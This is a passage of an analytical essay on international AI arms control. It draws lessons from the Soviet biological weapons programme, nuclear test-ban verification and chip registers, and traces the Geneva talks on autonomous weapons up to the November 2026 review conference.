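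Limits on research would be even harder to check, because a small team can have an important idea without using many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, some aimed at covert projects, but it presents them as candidates rather than as a working system. On present evidence, the methods for verifying limits on AI are not ready.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

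The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 appears to support the argument that early limits can drive work into secrecy. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed to give up an entire class of weapons that armies had seldom used, with no inspectors to check that they did. The Soviet Union then ran what FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes as by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

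In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union at first opposed the treaty but changed its position in 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the American and Soviet negotiators then deleted two important provisions from the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. At the end of that year, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme.

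The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly answered to the military.

In 1989 the director of one of the programme's main research institutes defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested to Moscow the next year, and programme officials helped write the reply. Ken Alibek, who delivered the reply to the foreign ministry, describes it in a book as "a lie from beginning to end", according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

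But the convention did not cause the programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it to a secret decree of 1928 and places the decision to expand it between 1969 and 1971. The secrecy also predated the convention. When a Soviet marshal said publicly in 1938 that the country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons if its enemies did, the civilian leadership considered the remark a gross indiscretion.

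Zilinskas explains the expansion mainly by domestic and military interests. Decades of political interference had crippled Soviet genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the leadership, wanted money for the new techniques of genetic engineering and saw that promising a weapon was the best way to get it. The military wanted to match any new American technology and was planning for war with the United States or China. The Soviet Union already had a programme to build on, and its large civilian biotechnology industry could hide the work.

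The Biological Weapons Convention probably made the Soviet weapons programme more secret. Zilinskas reports that officials classified the biological programme even more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Once the Soviet Union had signed the convention, it could not admit to having the weapons, even to deter an attack.

It is less clear whether American restraint added to the temptation. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners hoped to gain superiority from weapons that their adversaries didn't know about and couldn't defend against. That fits the claim that secret work brings a greater advantage when a rival has stopped. But the United States stopped on its own in 1969, before there was a treaty, so the Soviet government could have exploited American restraint without one.

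Many people in the programme also did not believe the Americans had stopped. The KGB told scientists that the United States was carrying on in secret, although Zilinskas thinks senior KGB officials knew this was false. American agencies made matters worse by using a double agent to send Moscow false reports of a continuing programme until mid-1971. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the reports did not affect the decision to violate the convention. If Soviet planners believed the American programme continued, they acted out of fear, and a treaty with good inspections might have reassured them.

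This evidence suggests that the convention failed to stop an existing programme and gave the Soviet government another reason to hide it. Zilinskas notes that the contemporary Soviet documents on the programme remain classified, so new evidence could change this view. Because the convention had no inspections, Moscow could sign it at little risk, but demanding inspections might have prevented any treaty. As Daley observes, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. Even after Yeltsin's admission, talks about access to Russia's military laboratories made no progress and ended in 1996.

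### Secret races and early tracking of chips

Supporters of early limits can reply that states also hide their work in unregulated races. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state with no agreement keeps inspectors out and arms anyway. The Soviet programme was secret for more than 40 years before the convention. Hidden work under a limit should therefore be compared with hidden work without one, and a limit at least gives other states grounds to ask questions.

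This reply works better for biological weapons than for AI, because outsiders can test many AI models soon after release, even if laboratories hide unreleased work. If a treaty banned companies from training stronger models, a government that wanted one anyway would have to hide it. An early limit could therefore leave rivals knowing less about each other than they do now.

Governments could reduce that danger by finding out where the chips are before they limit how anyone uses them. In the inequality, a limit raises G because rivals stop work, whereas a register of chips raises d and lets everybody carry on. If G is 150 and P is 50, a register that raised the chance of detection from 60% to 80% would make cheating unprofitable. It would also preserve most of the benefits that early limits would give up.

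*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the option of restraining AI if advanced chips become too hard to track. It recommends that they locate existing stocks now, require future chips to report their location, and limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly proposes a census based on manufacturers' records. The register would cover even fairly modest data-centre chips, because it is cheap to run and would make stricter oversight easier if those chips later prove dangerous.

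Delay makes secret AI work harder to detect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, but that governments might build some as they recognised what was at stake. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that rivals can probably see each other's AI projects fairly well only because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four.

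Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development. A government that opposes a halt could still want the register, since it would require little and keep a later halt possible.

Scher and colleagues argue that registering only new chips is not enough, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system. If a secret project needs 10,000 chips, it makes no difference whether they are a tenth of the world's stock or a thousandth.

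No register could prove that a state had no secret data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes this and notes that governments may be able to make companies falsify their records. But to stay hidden from a register, a secret project would have to obtain its chips without leaving a trace in the records of manufacturers, customs services or cloud companies. Barnett and Scher and other supporters of early tracking have a sound case on this point, because today's records will be hard to reconstruct later.

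### Better monitoring and the fear of spying

Registers and monitors also give information to rivals. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argued that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because states can use the information it gathers against each other. Daley argues that with AI this problem can be self-reinforcing.

Daley describes a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation and let a joint body monitor it. The body might need data on chips, networks and the work itself to check that a run stayed within its declared size. A rival could use these data to learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how often a laboratory runs experiments. It could also store the data and analyse them later with better AI.

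A government that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, and the first government becomes more afraid of spying. Better analysis can find more violations in the same data, but also more secrets. Domestic opponents of an agreement can add to the pressure by treating every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify compliance.

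Negotiators had a similar problem in 1963. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than scientific calculations. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

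The effect of better monitoring therefore depends on how the inspected state reacts. Suppose that an agreement needs a 75% chance of detection and that the data a state now provides give only 60%. Better analysis could raise this to 80% and make the agreement possible, but if the state responds by withholding data until the chance falls to 70%, the agreement is still impossible. Daley gives reasons to expect such a reaction but doesn't measure how large it would be, and the missile talks of the 1980s show that a well-designed instrument can prevent it.

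Daley wants AI monitoring to share a property of the missile sensor that he calls "filterability". The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what it has disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that the method could withstand a hostile state. He proposes that government agencies, laboratories and chip makers begin testing candidate systems before either side has settled its position on a treaty. These tests would not require anyone to stop work, so they would not increase the rewards of cheating.

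## How long agreements take and how fast AI changes

Before an agreement can limit what states do, experts have to define what it will limit and work out how to check compliance, which can involve joint tests of monitoring equipment. Diplomats then negotiate a text, governments ratify it, and somebody builds the organisation and instruments needed to check compliance. An agreement's lead time includes all these stages, which often overlap, so counting only the formal talks can make a treaty look much quicker than it was.

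### Four treaties

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began their final talks on a nuclear test ban on 15 July 1963 and initialled a treaty ten days later. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a history from Atomic Archive, years of discussion had already clarified views and narrowed the disagreements. The whole effort took eight years, according to the US National Archives' *Milestone Documents*. The three governments also finished quickly because they left out underground tests, which would have required inspections, so nobody had to build a monitoring organisation before the treaty took effect.

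The Chemical Weapons Convention took far longer, but the length depends on the starting point. The Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline* records that the disarmament conference in Geneva put chemical weapons on its agenda in August 1968 and set up a working group on them in March 1980. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiations before the conference adopted the text in September 1992. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, counts eight, from 1984. A former British official, writing on the blog of Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 2022), counts about twenty, from the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The chemical convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, more than 28 years after the subject reached the agenda.

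The United States and Russia negotiated New START much more quickly, in about a year, but they already had long practice with inspections under the 1991 START treaty. Formal talks on the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which extends the 1963 ban to underground tests, were also fairly short, but they followed many years of technical work.

| Treaty | Earlier work | Formal talks | From agreed text to entry into force |
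|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | Eight years of efforts | 10 days in July 1963 | 11 weeks |
| Chemical weapons | On the agenda from 1968 | 12 years, 1980–92 | 4 years 8 months |
| Comprehensive test ban | Expert group from 1976 | Under 3 years, 1994–96 | Not in force |
| New START | From the mid-2000s | About 1 year, 2009–10 | 10 months |

The last column varies partly because the treaties had different requirements. A treaty between two states needs two ratifications, while a treaty open to all usually needs dozens. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must agree. The chemical convention also needed a new inspectorate. A Preparatory Commission spent four years building it and finishing tasks the negotiators had left. Bennett finds that this slow start did the convention no lasting harm, and suggests that states naturally take longer to join a treaty with intrusive inspections.

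The ban on anti-personnel mines, which has no inspectorate, took about a year to negotiate and entered into force in March 1999, about 18 months after states adopted it. A simple rule on AI might therefore take two or three years. A limit that needs inspections would probably take longer, unless much of the work were already done. These estimates may be optimistic. *The Tragedy of Productivity* rates AI as harder to agree on than past arms control on most of eight dimensions, though its ratings are qualitative judgements.

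### Short political openings

In a study published by the Secure World Foundation, an American space security organisation, Bennett examined how arms control treaties come about by interviewing 21 negotiators, officials and other experts and comparing ten treaties. He concludes that a treaty succeeds when many political conditions are favourable at the same time, that nobody can reliably predict when this will happen, and that the opportunity may soon pass. The treaties that succeeded had usually been in preparation for years or decades, with definitions and inspection methods largely worked out before formal talks began.

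A single event, such as an invasion or a change of leader, can suddenly end or create an opportunity for an agreement. Interviewees told Bennett that the United States and the Soviet Union abandoned talks on banning anti-satellite weapons because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. France strongly opposed a ban on anti-personnel mines but reversed its position after Jacques Chirac became president in 1995.

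In a passage headed "Flawless timing", Bennett treats the chemical weapons convention as an exception to most of his findings. Many states owned the weapons, the ingredients had civilian uses, and the treaty imposed intrusive inspections and a deadline for destroying stocks. Each of these should have made agreement harder, and interviewees described the result as close to a miracle. Bennett thinks the treaty succeeded because several powerful governments pushed for it at once, negotiators finished it in the unusually favourable early 1990s, it built on the 1925 protocol, and people found the weapons especially repugnant.

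Only part of that explanation concerns timing, and one case can't show how much each part mattered. The diplomats who formed the working group in 1980 couldn't have known that the Cold War would end within about a decade, so the process ended at a good time largely by luck. By Bennett's account, states that championed the convention had been working on its verification for some thirty years, so the work was available when relations between the superpowers improved.

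Bennett mostly studied successes, because he chose his ten treaties from 35 partly for having been widely ratified and obeyed. He had hoped to examine proposals that failed completely, but his interviewees could not identify them precisely enough. So even if most successful treaties had long preparation, his study can't show how often long preparation leads to a treaty. Many interviewees had also spent their careers on such preparation and had reason to think it valuable. The dates in his database are also rough. For example, it puts the first suggestion of a partial test ban in 1963, years after governments began discussing one.

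### Twenty years of preparing for a test ban

The work of the Group of Scientific Experts is the best-documented case of technical preparation without political agreement. Test-ban talks had long been stuck on how to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. In 1958 experts meeting in Geneva designed a network of about 170 monitoring posts, but governments never built it. Scientists kept meeting occasionally until 1973. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and the work needed a permanent group with an official mandate.

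The Geneva conference created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976 to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse their data. The group had no authority to negotiate a treaty. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, reports in *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) that there was "little or no political appetite" for a test ban at the time, and that the group's research continued independently of the political talks.

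The group began with simple data, the arrival time and strength of a signal, which analysts at each station read off a paper record and sent by telex over the weather services' network. The first worldwide test, in 1984, relied mainly on these figures. In the second, in 1991, participants also exchanged full recordings over faster links, with experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The third began in January 1995 with a prototype of a single international centre, and more than 50 countries took part. The group held its last meeting in August 1996, a month before states adopted the treaty.

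Because of this preparation, negotiators did not have to start by asking whether seismic monitoring was possible when talks opened in 1994. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, they had to take the group's work into account. The prototype centre kept running until 2000, and its software then moved to the treaty organisation in Vienna. Many of the scientists took jobs there or served as delegates.

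The 1963 test ban shows what can happen without such preparation. Governments were ready to agree on limits to nuclear testing that summer, but scientists still could not reliably identify underground explosions, and the monitoring network designed in 1958 had not been built. States banned the tests they could already monitor and kept testing underground for decades. Better seismology might not have changed this, since both superpowers may have wanted to keep testing, but it would have removed one of their main reasons for excluding underground tests from the ban.

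### How quickly AI changes

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning. People could solve all of its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. This improvement took eight months, less time than the formal talks on New START. A high score doesn't show that a model has dangerous capabilities, and developers may have worked on this kind of problem because the test existed. But officials who still relied on the March results at the end of the year would have badly underestimated AI's reasoning.

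The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling, by a factor of about 13 a year according to a September 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. At that rate, a score that costs $1 million to reach when a one-year negotiation opens would cost about $77,000 when the negotiation closes. More firms and governments could then afford it, and an agreement might need more parties than the negotiators had planned for.

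Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued for four years, quarterly sales would be about 39 times as large. A chip register designed for today's sales could be far too small by the time a treaty took effect.

### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose a dangerous capability has a 20% chance of arriving in each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that it arrives within n years is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. If states begin a four-year process today, the capability has a 59% chance of arriving before they finish. If they wait two years to begin, the chance is 74%. For a one-year process begun today, it is 20%.

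States may be able to do three years of technical work before they are willing to negotiate, leaving only one year for negotiation and ratification. They could not shorten a four-year process that much just by hurrying. Suppose political will appears three years from now. States that had already done the technical work would finish four years from now, with a 59% chance of being too late. States that started the technical work only then would finish seven years from now, with a 79% chance of being too late.

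Preparation matters even more if political openings are short. Suppose an opening has a 30% chance of closing each year. It then has a 70% chance of lasting one year but only a 24% chance of lasting four. If openings close independently of progress in AI, states that have finished the technical work have a 56% chance of reaching agreement before the opening closes or the capability arrives, compared with about 10% for states starting from nothing.

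These figures assume the yearly risk stays constant. If AI speeds up its own development, the risk would rise and long processes would do worse. The example is also too pessimistic in treating an agreement as useless once the capability exists, because a late limit might still slow the capability's spread or restrict its use.

### Whether preparation without political will is wasted

Critics of early technical work can point to two cases in which it did not soon lead to a treaty. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but states did not adopt a comprehensive ban for almost another thirty years. For decades, diplomats have discussed a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons, and a UN expert group has studied what it might contain, but formal negotiations have never begun. Bennett attributes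 this partly to the cost of verification but mainly to opposition from India and Pakistan, each of which thought the treaty would favour the other.

Good preparation does not guarantee ratification either. Twenty years of seismology had convinced negotiators that a comprehensive test ban could be verified, but the US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, and it can't enter into force without the United States. Woo and Hoell, in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, identify doubts about verification as a main reason for the rejection, along with doubts about keeping American warheads reliable without testing.

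The worked example allows for such failures. If a political opening has a 10% chance of appearing each year, the chance that one appears before the dangerous capability is about 29%. States that had finished their technical work would then have a 16% chance of agreeing in time, compared with about 3% for unprepared states. Preparation usually would not produce a timely agreement, but it could still be worth paying for, because work like the group's costs little compared with the harm that an agreement might prevent.

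The test-ban work has also been useful without a treaty in force. Woo and Hoell point out that the monitoring network detected North Korea's nuclear tests, and Bennett's interviewees say the network does much to strengthen the norm against testing. A similar network for AI might help governments notice large training runs even if they never agreed to limit them.

Governments also find it easier to support technical work than a treaty. In 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 175 to none to have experts study how to verify nuclear disarmament, even though states disagreed deeply about disarmament itself. Such votes make preparation possible, but they are weak evidence of political will, because a government can send scientists to meetings without committing to anything. It could even use the meetings as an excuse to delay negotiations.

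For AI, a more serious risk is that the work goes out of date. The seismologists had to replace their telex system as communications improved, but the earthquakes and explosions they monitored stayed the same. AI developers keep changing what monitors would have to detect. Daley notes that models can gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run. A threshold based on training alone could therefore miss these abilities.

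Daley takes the seismologists' work as proof that joint testing can come before political agreement, but considers it an imperfect model because it took two decades and relied on established arms control institutions. He wants short rounds of testing that researchers can revise, beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Each round would measure what a system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. This seems better than designing one complete system and waiting for governments to want it. Trained staff, working relationships and inspection procedures would probably stay useful longer than any particular threshold.

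### The Asilomar process

One current attempt to prepare before governments are ready began in Pacific Grove, California, on 8 and 9 April 2026. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together more than 100 people from universities, governments, American national laboratories and the AI industry to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers named the effort the Asilomar process, after a 1975 conference where scientists considered the risks of combining DNA from different organisms.

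In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) explain why they wanted a new forum. New START had expired in February without a replacement. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document, and negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft. They argue that developers, governments and weapons experts each understand only part of the problem and have no standing forum in which to compare what they know. They also report that AI companies are competing for the few people qualified to work on it. Training more people adds to the lead time, and a diplomatic deadline can't shorten that training much.

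After the meeting, the organisers published seven principles. One would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, and another would require AI developers to help anticipate risks. Others, such as one that says AI must protect human survival, are too general to guide an inspector or a drafter. Shaw and colleagues, who are describing their own project, say that several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed the need for the process. They acknowledge that it must now reach people who were not already convinced.

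So far the Asilomar process resembles the occasional expert meetings before 1976 more than the group that followed them. That group tested equipment and had a mandate from an intergovernmental conference, which gave states a reason to pay for stations and trials. The Asilomar process has involved companies that governments cannot do without, but it has no such mandate and has not announced any trials of monitoring methods. The organisers plan a second conference for April 2027. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, which is shorter than the gap between the two conferences, so technical groups would need to work between conferences to keep up.

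## What delay has meant for autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Meanwhile, armies have begun to use AI to find targets and have deployed some drones that can strike on their own. Delay may have made these weapons harder to give up. But the convention requires every party's agreement, and the main military powers are rivals, so a treaty might have failed at any date.

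### How armies come to depend on a weapon

A weapon usually starts to become entrenched in armed forces when it is tested. After a successful test, officers can plan around the weapon, and it enters doctrine, the guidance on how an army fights. Commanders train with it and may cut the forces it replaces. Procurement contracts commit money for years, which gives manufacturers, their workers and local politicians an interest in keeping the weapon. Once rivals have built the same weapon, a government that gives it up alone is at a disadvantage.

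Multiple-warhead missiles, which can send several nuclear warheads to separate targets, went through these stages within a few years. The United States first tested them in 1968, partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and began deploying them in 1970. That year it offered the Soviet Union a ban that included on-site inspections. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested its own version, offered a ban that would still have allowed testing, and neither side accepted the other's terms.

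The SALT I agreement of 1972 capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. A treaty signed the same day strictly limited missile defences. That removed much of the original reason for multiple-warhead missiles, but the United States kept deploying them. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and soon deployed them too.

Putting multiple warheads on each missile made both sides less safe. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a missile in its silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker must use two missiles to destroy one. If each carries ten, a single missile can destroy five, so in a crisis both sides have a reason to fire first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists multiple warheads among the advances that made deterrence unstable.

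The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. The United States later removed the extra warheads from its land-based missiles, while Russia kept many of its own. A state can therefore choose to give up an entrenched weapon, but twenty years of deployment had made a joint ban much harder to reach. Talks before the first test might also have failed, since the two sides would still have disagreed about inspections.

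Militaries are now writing doctrine and buying systems for some uses of AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, describe a Pentagon strategy to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services. AI would sort the information so that commanders could decide faster. The strategy extends to allies and includes work on linking the system to nuclear command. Defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to supply such tools. The programme is unfinished, and in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its spending and measure progress.

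Companies don't always push for wider use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

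Autonomous attack may become entrenched less visibly than missiles did. An army that already owns drones may need only new software to let them choose targets. It has a reason to add that software, because a drone that loses its radio link to jamming is useless unless it can finish the attack alone. An army that then gave up autonomy would lose part of the value of drones it had already bought. It could easily switch the function off, but its rivals would have trouble confirming that the function was off.

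### From informal meetings to an agreed text

In 2013 the parties to the CCW asked their chairperson to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met three times between 2014 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

The parties endorsed 11 guiding principles from the group, but by the December 2021 review conference many governments wanted more. Switzerland (2021), speaking for 16 states including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said the outcome of the group's latest work had "disappointed us deeply". The parties extended the talks anyway, and in November 2023 they gave the group three years to write a set of "elements of an instrument", a term that can mean a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

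A month earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Their *Joint call by the UN Secretary General and the President* argued that it was "not too late to take action" despite growing reports of testing and use. In the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the parties had also asked the experts to finish early if they could, preferably before the end of 2025.

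The group missed the earlier date. It had only ten days of formal meetings a year, or 30 in all. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, though they had agreed in advance to keep it short.

Support for a treaty grew during these years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 70 by the end of the expert group's session in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. By August, these states included 66 of the 128 CCW parties, slightly more than half, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

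Governments were also discussing military AI outside the CCW. In February 2026 they met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that covers all military uses of AI and produces voluntary commitments. Most of the countries there, including the United States and China, did not endorse the summit's declaration. The leading powers therefore withheld their support even in a forum without binding rules or a veto.

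On 4 September 2026 the CCW experts adopted a report by consensus. It describes autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, and calls for human judgement and control. It also covers ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

The GGE on LAWS took years to agree on a description of autonomous weapons. An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), described them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On the last day in September, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

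Under a capability test, a state can't avoid a ban by claiming that it built the weapon for something else, as it can under the purpose test in the laser protocol. But a capability test covers many more systems, including some that few governments would want to ban, so a treaty would need further rules to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

The chair also explained that if officers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, the officers have chosen the group of targets. If they instead give the weapon a category, such as any tank in an area, and let it select which ones to attack, the weapon falls within the description.

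The report left out a good deal. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* notes campaigners' complaint that the report omits weapons designed to strike people directly. At a preparatory meeting the following week for November's Review Conference, Austria said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed topics that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on how far a system may change its own mission settings. Both statements come from an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

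The American delegate at that meeting also listed reviews of modified systems as unresolved, along with how the existing laws of war apply. France and the United States therefore agreed on some of the remaining technical work, though France was open to negotiating a new instrument and the United States wanted something closer to guidelines.

### The conference of November 2026

In October, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed a quick schedule, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group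 that criticised the eventual outcome.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution called for negotiations on an "instrument", so a state could support it without favouring a binding treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reported after the conference that Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

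The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what followed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. On Friday the draft changed from a "framework protocol" to a "protocol", and then to an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

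At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By about half past three, both had been removed. Under the final text, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, with its legal force to be decided later.

The tasks the parties have set since 2013 show some progress. United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025) reproduce the mandates of 2021 and 2023.

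| Year of decision | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the technology informally |
| 2016 | Continue in a formal expert group |
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts have moved from discussing measures to drafting a complete text. The verb in their mandate may also matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding convention in 2024. It is more serious that the mandate no longer includes "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions", because the experts could now fulfil it by writing guidelines.

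The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). A Swiss foreign ministry statement, reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), described the result as a mandate to begin drafting rules on the use of these weapons.

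Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty or even an agreed start to treaty negotiations. If the experts finish on time and the parties adopt a protocol in November 2028, states will still have to ratify it. The laser protocol entered into force about two years and nine months after its adoption. At the same pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons would take effect in August 2031, almost 18 years after the first mandate.

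### Autonomous weapons and AI targeting in recent wars

Wars repeatedly began or escalated while the talks were still under way. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two months after the 2021 conference. The war in Gaza began in October 2023, a month before the parties gave the experts their three-year task. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, two days before the experts' spring session.

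News reports from these wars often do not distinguish autonomous attacks from AI-assisted targeting, in which software proposes or ranks targets and people decide whether to strike. Someone who approves a proposal within seconds may add little to the decision, but a treaty on autonomous weapons might still not cover the software.

Reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine disagree. Transformer has attributed daily casualties there to autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones that can strike independently have appeared in conflict zones only in select instances. These activists want a ban, so they have little reason to play down the use of such weapons.

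Part of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Some drones fly the last stretch by themselves after an operator has picked the target. A weapon that can only pursue a target chosen by its operator would seem to fall outside the experts' description, going by the chair's explanation in September, while a drone that searches an area and picks a vehicle falls within it. Both may look the same on video, so footage of a strike is usually poor evidence of autonomy.

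The evidence from Gaza mainly concerns AI-assisted targeting. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told journalists anonymously that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men as suspected militants, and that officers still approved its suggestions, though often after very brief checks. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. Several insiders gave similar accounts, which makes the claim hard to dismiss, but outsiders can't check how the system affected particular strikes.

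Senior American officials have confirmed that the Pentagon used an AI-powered program to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technology*. Their confirmation is better evidence of use than anonymous testimony, but it doesn't show how well the program worked or how much people relied on it.

The evidence is much weaker for the widely repeated claim linking the American military's Maven system to the missile strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war in Iran. Wan and colleagues make this link based on a press report, and the error they describe is outdated data that still marked the school as a military site. People using the same data could have made the same mistake, so this account does not establish that AI caused the strike.

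The evidence for Sudan is weaker still. The News International lists Sudan among the conflicts where the use of autonomous weapons has caused alarm, but it describes no specific attack there.

In Renic's terms, then, autonomous attack may still be in the period when a weapon is new and in limited use, while AI-assisted targeting has probably passed it, at least in the best-equipped armies. The CCW talks have concentrated on autonomous attack. Because that use is less entrenched, there is a better chance that a rule could still affect what armies do, but the talks leave out AI-assisted targeting, for which the evidence from recent wars is better.

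### Arguments for and against a treaty

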